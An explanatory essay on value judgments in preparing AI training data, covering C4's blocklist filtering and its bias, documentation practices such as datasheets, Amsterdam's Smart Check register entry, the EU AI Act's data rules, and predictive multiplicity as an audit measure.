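A base model learns mostly from web text, and developers decide which pages to keep. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited C4, a collection that Google researchers had made from an April 2019 copy of the web and used to train the T5 language model. C4's filters removed very short pages, placeholder text, and pages that language-detection software gave less than a 99% probability of being in English. They also removed every page containing a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

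| Version of C4 | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, otherwise unfiltered | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list removed about 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the text, so the pages it removed were on average over three times as long as those it kept. This is expected when a single listed word is enough to remove a page. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and these words are distributed at random, a 100-word page has a 1% chance of removal and a 1,400-word page has a 13% chance.

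Dodge and colleagues found that the word list disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people. Whoever applied it probably wanted to keep out pornography and abuse. But a rule that cannot distinguish a slur from a discussion of the slur, or pornography from health advice, produces a great many false positives to avoid a few false negatives. Deciding how many false positives are acceptable is a question of inductive risk.

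Makers of web text collections often borrow their blocklists. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR, a collection whose makers identify adult pages with a blocklist of about 3.7 million entries that schools commonly use to control internet access. A list meant for schoolchildren may be too strict for a model that will answer adults' questions about sex.

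The choice of websites also affects how positively a dataset portrays different ethnic groups. Across C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. A language model trained partly on C4 showed a bias in the same direction, though this correlation does not prove that C4 caused it.

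Many later filters replace word bans with a "quality" score for each page, typically from a classifier trained on text that someone considers good. If that text came mostly from encyclopaedias and newspapers, a polished page full of factual errors could score higher than an accurate forum post in dialect. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) treats this kind of selection as an expression of "language ideologies", or beliefs about whose language is good.

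### Training without filters

Developers have had a practical reason to filter text, because models trained on selected text usually perform better for the same amount of computing. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether this remains true when computing is plentiful. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from the web, keeping between 50.4% and 2.1% of the sample. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times.

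The smallest models never did as well on the unfiltered sample as on most of the filtered versions. But models with at least 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, did best with no filter. Even adding pages with their words in random order helped the larger models. The comparison puts the strictest filter at a disadvantage, because it left only about 14 million tokens to train on, whereas the real version of that dataset has trillions. Large enough models also did better with no filter than with a looser one, in samples of up to 10 billion tokens.

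Mohri and colleagues estimate that for the whole web collection, training without filters would start to outperform training with that looser filter once a run uses about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. This is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far, so developers still have good reason to filter. The experiments also left out the later training stages in which developers teach a model how to behave.

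Dropping the filters would not remove the value judgments. The researchers measured success by how well a model predicted text from three other collections, including C4 and a set of educational pages, and somebody had already selected that text as worth predicting. Training without filters also means accepting the web as it is, including who gets to publish on it. About half of the pages in C4 were hosted in the United States, and for every hundred of those, only three or four were hosted in India.

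Mohri and colleagues argue that unfiltered text does little harm because it seldom contradicts the facts. For questions on astronomy, a search returned about 14 times as many pages supporting the right answer as refuting it. Insults and one-sided views about a religion cannot be checked this way. If the efficiency argument for filtering weakens, developers who still want to exclude pages that contain them will have to defend the decision on moral grounds.

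### Access to the data behind released models

Nearly all of these audits depend on data that someone chose to publish. Anthropic's 2022 data is still widely used, and Obi and colleagues counted over 109,000 downloads and at least 156 models trained on it, but it may have little in common with what the company uses today. Dodge and colleagues note that the makers of GPT-3 built a web collection similar to C4 and did not release it. Christian and colleagues report that no major laboratory had openly released a reward model by early 2025, so the ten they studied came from smaller companies and independent developers. The documentation for those models was too poor to trace a strange score to a particular choice.

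Dolci is an exception because its makers published the data together with the models they trained on it, which let Bhalla and colleagues trace a pattern from the labels to a model's answers. Other developers could run the same tests on their own data and give outsiders only the totals, as Amsterdam did with its welfare records.

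## Documentation, legal duties and audits put to the test

Few organisations publish their training data as Dolci's makers did, and an agency that holds welfare files or asylum interviews is usually not allowed to. Outsiders then depend on written records, the law, and audits that leave the data in place. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, base their standard for such records on English administrative law, under which courts review how a public body reached a decision. They recommend recording both human and technical choices, from commissioning a system through to its effects. They add that an account of those choices must go to someone who can discuss it and impose consequences. A remedy can therefore fail because it reveals too little or because the people who learn of a doubtful choice cannot change it.

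### Datasheets and annotation records

The best-known form of record is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*. The makers of a dataset answer standard questions about its purpose, contents, collection, preparation and uses. Some of these questions would expose choices like those in Ms Doyle's file. They cover what information is missing from individual records and why, whether anyone removed records or filled in missing values, whether the makers kept the raw data, and whether others can obtain the cleaning software.

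If the team answered honestly, a reader would learn that it had entered £1,100 for March and replaced the £5,300 in June. The form has no question about what else the team considered or how the results would have differed. The question about raw data partly makes up for this, because anyone with access to the original file can try the other options. In Rotterdam, the question about missing information might have led someone to find out what the language code 0 meant before the city used it in a model.

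Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) designed *CrowdWorkSheets* for labels that depend on annotators' judgment. Its questions cover which parts of the task are subjective, whose perspectives the dataset's makers sought, whether they analysed disagreement, and how individual answers relate to the final labels. The answer to the last question would show whether the makers kept a 60–40 vote as a split, recorded only the majority answer, or discarded the vote.

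A complete and honest form can still leave a serious problem hidden. For example, "The label is the patient's total cost of care" would be an accurate entry for the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined. They found the label bias by comparing the label with signs of illness, and neither form requires that comparison.

Many people also leave the forms incomplete. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even in the popular group, the section on considerations for using the data, where warnings about bias belong, made up only 2.1% of the text. These figures count words and filled sections, so they probably overstate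 how much a reader could learn.

People who fill in documentation forms may not see what the questions are for. Heger and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer questions from the datasheet. The practitioners did not connect the questions with the ethical issues behind them, and often struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know. They wanted software to do as much of the documenting as possible, but although software can count missing values, it cannot supply reasons that nobody recorded.

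The evidence about readers is more encouraging. Boyd (2021) gave engineers an unfamiliar dataset, some with a datasheet and some without, and concluded that datasheets helped them notice and understand ethical issues. None of these three studies examined whether documentation changed how a system in use treated people, so the objection that datasheets are paperwork that changes nothing still stands. That objection is easy to overstate, though, because one sentence written in 2016 could have explained why ProPublica's file omits 756 defendants.

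### A record of one choice

Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information can hide what matters, whether or not anyone intends it, and that an incomplete record can direct blame to the wrong place. If a team documents two hundred columns in equal detail, few people will read the result. Black and colleagues propose "pipeline cards" to help practitioners consider fairness at each stage of building a model. A shorter alternative is to document only the choices that count as value judgments under the test proposed earlier, along with the options the team rejected.

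The table shows such an entry for Ms Doyle's agency, with invented figures. It also shows the information on the equivalent choice in *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's algorithm register. That entry's English text is a machine translation.

| | Invented entry for the benefits agency | Amsterdam's register entry |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | When a late report counts as deliberate misreporting | When a past application counts as worth investigating |
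| Option taken | Only if the file shows that the claimant knew of the duty and ignored it | Not given, beyond "trained on historical data" |
| Option rejected | Any report over a month late without a documented reason | Not given |
| Reason | The agency considers accusing an honest claimant four times as bad as missing a dishonest one | Not given |
| Who decided | The director of benefits, against the advice of the fraud unit | Not given |
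| Who is affected | Mainly people with irregular hours, who have more changes to report | Applicants in general |
| Measured effect | Of 1,000 test claims, the model flags 60 under the chosen rule and 110 under the rejected one, including 45 under both | More equal treatment on "almost all" sensitive characteristics, without figures |

A claimants' group that reads the agency's entry can argue that four is too low, and the fraud unit can argue that it is too high. The last row shows that the chosen rule changes the result for 80 people, although the total number of flags falls by only 50. The model flags 15 of these people only under the chosen rule and 65 only under the rejected one.

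Measuring effects takes time and computing. If the agency changes one of its seven two-way choices at a time, it needs to train eight models, compared with 128 for every combination. Eight small models take little computing to train, and testing a random sample of the combinations would reveal some of the interactions between choices. For a large language model, even one extra training run may cost too much, in which case the developer would have to test the choice on a smaller model or only on the reward model.

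A team could also invent a respectable reason after making a decision. The entry does not prevent this, but recording a date and a named decision-maker makes it riskier, and an auditor with the raw data can check the measured effect.

Amsterdam's entry documents the model's data and the human review well. It lists the data sources, which include the population register and the applicant's housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. It explains that one employee checks each flag, a second investigates and a third makes the decision, and it links to the city's data protection assessment.

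The same reader could not have learned from the entry that more than half of the training cases had the label "worthy", or that investigators could interpret this label differently. The entry also leaves out the cut-off, the reweighting of the training data and the measure of fairness that the city chose. Outsiders know about these choices mainly because Amsterdam cooperated with journalists.

The city also did not correct the entry after the pilot. It last changed the page in September 2025, two years after the end date given there. The text still says that a decision will follow "upon completion of the pilot", and that the model can judge applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally. In the pilot, the model did not judge applications better than staff, and new gaps by sex and nationality appeared. A register entry that keeps a developer's predictions but omits the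 results can mislead people more than no entry would.

### The EU's rules on data preparation

The EU's AI Act makes some of this record-keeping a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online edition of the rule with the July 2026 amendments, requires developers to manage their design choices, the origin of their data, and operations such as annotation, labelling and cleaning. Developers must also state their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". For Ms Doyle's agency, this means writing down the assumption that an overpayment indicates dishonesty, much as Jacobs and Wallach wrote out the equation for income and status.

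Article 10 is weaker on what developers should then do. It requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. That helps with mistakes such as Rotterdam's unexplained language code, but not with a disputed label such as "investigation worthy". It also requires developers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take appropriate steps against them, but it does not specify which measure of fairness to use. Amsterdam could have met such a duty with any of the fairness measures it considered.

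Annex IV of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires technical documentation to include the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, decisions about trade-offs, how the developer obtained and selected the data, the labelling procedures and the cleaning methods. This comes close to the model entry, but the annex does not expressly require developers to record the options they rejected or what effect choosing them would have had. The *Data and data governance guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, explains the Act's data rules and has separate sections on sampling, aggregation and labelling.

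The documentation goes to authorities, not to the public. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain it through the market surveillance authority, but gives claimants and journalists no such power. A public database will list high-risk systems with a short description, but the public will not be able to see entries for policing, migration and asylum. An equality body with enough staff could therefore discover a doubtful labelling rule that the people affected have no way to find.

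Whether any of these rules apply depends on what a system is for. The European Commission's *Essential Services* and *Migration, asylum and border control management* give examples that closely match systems described earlier. The table shows how the rules would treat similar systems in the EU.

| Type of system | Likely treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Flags benefit applications for investigation, like Smart Check | High-risk |
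| Infers an asylum seeker's origin from speech, like Germany's DIAS | High-risk |
| Looks for discrepancies that bear on an applicant's credibility | High-risk |
| Summarises asylum interviews, like the British tool | Exempt if the summary is neutral |
| Searches past asylum decisions for patterns | Exempt if it only checks quality and proposes no outcomes |
| Predicts whether someone will reoffend, for police or prison authorities | High-risk, or banned if it relies solely on profiling |

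*AI Act Documents* also covers systems that authorities use to reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, so a model like Rotterdam's, which scored existing recipients, would probably be covered. *High risk AI systems*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the assessment of evidence as another example in policing.

The exemption for summaries is hard to defend. The Commission withdraws it from a system that adds something the applicant did not say, assesses credibility or applies the law, but does not mention one that leaves something out. By contrast, one of the conditions for software that sorts documents into a case file is that it omits nothing. A summary has to omit most of an interview, possibly including a correction on which the applicant's credibility depends. The Commission could reply that officials still have to review the information themselves, but summaries are meant to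 save them some of that reading.

Developers who rely on an exemption must still document their reasons and register the system. The 2026 amendments removed two items from the registration form, including the summary of those reasons. National authorities can request the full assessment.

The amendments also postponed Article 10 for welfare, asylum and policing systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legislators explained the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were late. Systems already in use by the new date have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that introduces a fraud model in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 10 applies. Changing the label ought to count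 as a significant design change, since the model would then be predicting something else, but the amendment does not give that example.

No one can yet show that these rules improve data preparation, because no welfare or asylum authority has had to follow them. Small companies and some medium-sized ones may use a simplified form to document their systems, which partly answers the objection about cost. But a small supplier's model can affect as many claimants as a large supplier's.

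### Public documents about language models

General-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, come under a different duty. Article 53 of the Act requires their developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The duty took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The 2026 amendments did not change the article.

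In the Commission's template for the summary, developers list the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, and state whether they trained on users' data or on the output of other models. This would help a newspaper find out whether a developer had copied its website, but it would be less useful to someone who wanted to know why a model handles dialect badly. Developers also describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, but that description need not cover filters applied to lawful text, such as the word list that removed so much African American English from C4. The EU's AI Office can find out more, because it can request documentation in which developers must describe their cleaning and filtering methods.

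Some developers also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Both set priorities for cases where instructions or values conflict, and both directly affect training data. When OpenAI released the first Model Spec in 2024, it planned to use the document to guide researchers and annotators. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 explains that Claude models use the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

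A published specification lets outsiders test a model against its developer's stated intentions. If a developer states that its model should discuss both sides of a political dispute and the model refuses, critics can call this a failure without guessing what the company wanted. A specification also lets people debate the stated values themselves, which a table of preference data does not encourage them to do.

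The specification does not show how those values reached the labels. Two companies could publish the same sentence about respecting different viewpoints even if one kept every vote on a disputed answer and the other recorded only the majority's choice. To tell them apart, a reader would need to know who the annotators were, what instructions they followed, how the company combined their answers and which examples it discarded. The specification would also leave out accidental patterns. Nobody working on Community Alignment set out to penalise sustainability, so a statement of intentions would not have mentioned it.

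Companies can reasonably object that publishing detailed annotation instructions would help competitors, or people looking for ways around a model's safeguards. But much of the information they don't publish carries little of this risk. NVIDIA, for example, published the number of its annotators, their countries, the rating scale, and the rule for dropping conflicting scores.

### Reporting how often similar models disagree

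Ms Doyle still cannot learn from documents about a whole system whether another reasonable model would have left her alone. American discrimination law has sometimes led investigators to look for such models. Black and colleagues explain that if a lender's model disadvantages a protected group, the law may require the lender to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that performs equally well. In the Upstart case, the investigators used applicants' race only to compare finished models, because adjusting a model by race could itself have been unlawful. No rule set how much accuracy an alternative could lose and still count as performing equally well. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give this kind of enforcement low priority, so this route is now less promising.

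Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a measure that could apply to every person a system scores. Predictive multiplicity means that many models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. The developer trains a set of models, keeps those whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best one, and counts their predictions for each person. If *n*₁ models flag the person and *n*₀ do not, the conflict ratio is

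min(*n*₁, *n*₀) / (*n*₁ + *n*₀).

The ratio is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. If all 128 of the agency's models are accurate enough to keep and 70 of them flag Ms Doyle, her ratio is 58/128, or about 0.45. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that developers give agencies a tool for calculating this ratio, and that agencies not rely on the model alone when the ratio is high.

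The calculation does not need a vast number of models. For a simplified version of the COMPAS data, an exhaustive method found more than two million sufficiently accurate decision trees, and for 52% of the people, at least one tree disagreed with the others. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained just 500 trees by ordinary means and found disagreement for 48%. Varying the training data mattered more than adding models. In an artificial dataset where half the cases were undecidable, 10,000 models trained on the same records missed much of the disagreement, while 200 models trained on random resamples came fairly close to the right answer.

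The results also depend on which models count as equally good. In the experiment on American employment data, the best model classified 77.6% of people correctly, and the researchers accepted any model within ten percentage points of it. Few agencies would consider a model with 68% accuracy a serious alternative. A stricter limit would probably reduce the disagreement, so whoever sets the limit influences how arbitrary the system appears.

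The legal argument is weaker than the technical one. Frohnapfel and colleagues rely on passages in the Act that call for a system's accuracy for "specific persons". But the full wording is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a developer could argue that separate figures for men and women are enough. The researchers present their measure as one possible way to comply and acknowledge that their advice to agencies goes beyond current duties.

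The measure has a larger gap for value judgments in data preparation. The experiments resampled records, added small errors and dropped input columns, but every model in a set learned the same label. If all the models predict overpayment, they may agree about Ms Doyle and give her a ratio near 0, although a model of deliberate misreporting would not flag her. To catch this, the agency would have to train a separate set for each defensible label and report the results side by side. It could not simply pool the sets by accuracy, because 75% accuracy at predicting overpayments is not comparable to 75% accuracy at predicting deliberate misreporting. A low ratio is also no evidence that the labels are unbiased, because models trained on one district's excess of reviews can agree on the same wrong prediction.

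### Testing data that cannot leave the agency

Privacy is the usual reason for refusing an audit, and it is often a good one. The 2026 amendments allow developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if no other data would do. Developers must not give other parties access to the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends. Remote testing of the kind Amsterdam allowed complies with the access rule because outsiders receive only totals. The deletion rule could later prevent an auditor who doubts the correction from repeating the test, because the data may no longer exist.

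Totals can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose an auditor asks how many people in a district the model flagged, and the agency answers 41. The auditor then asks for the same figure without speakers of one rare language, and the agency answers 40. If the district has only one such speaker, the auditor now knows that the model flagged that person. An agency can refuse to report on groups below a minimum size, which protects small minorities' privacy but makes it harder to discover that the model treats them badly. A trusted examiner would reduce this problem by reviewing small groups' results at the agency and publishing only a conclusion.

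Remote tests have mostly examined finished models. Testing data preparation would require the agency to run the auditor's alternative rule on the raw records, retrain the model and report who fares differently. This is technically simple if the agency has kept the raw data and its preparation code. Amsterdam could not reproduce its split between training and test data, which suggests that some agencies would fail at the first step. The datasheet's question about keeping raw data may therefore help a later audit more than its questions about ethics.

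### Participation by affected people

Records and tests can help identify a value judgment but not decide who should make it. Many researchers want the people a system affects to take part. Cobbe and colleagues caution against expecting the public to study how models work, and argue that people care more about a system's purpose and results. Ms Doyle, for example, can have a view on whether reporting a change seven weeks late makes someone dishonest without understanding logistic regression.

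Participation can influence a finished system. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with an American charity that matches donated food with organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of how they thought the charity should allocate donations. The algorithm combined the models' rankings by Borda count, so each person's priorities affected every recommendation. The researchers report that the algorithm distributed food more fairly and that the process exposed inconsistencies in the staff's own decisions. However, the participants broadly shared a goal, and welfare claimants and fraud investigators may not.

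Amsterdam's Participation Council had less power, since the city went ahead with its pilot despite the council's objection. Critics say such consultation gives a project legitimacy without changing the main decision. The AI Act does little to address this criticism, since its preamble only suggests that public bodies could involve representatives of affected groups when they assess a system's impact on fundamental rights.

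An agency could go further and give a panel of claimants a binding vote on specific entries, such as the rule for late reports. Opponents might reply that claimants do not represent the taxpayers who fund the benefits. Betz's argument that legitimate institutions should set collective goals also applies to an unelected panel as much as to a data team. A city council could address both concerns by voting on the entry instead, after reviewing the panel's objections and the measured effects. The councillors might still overrule the panel, but they would have to do so in public, and voters could hold them responsible.
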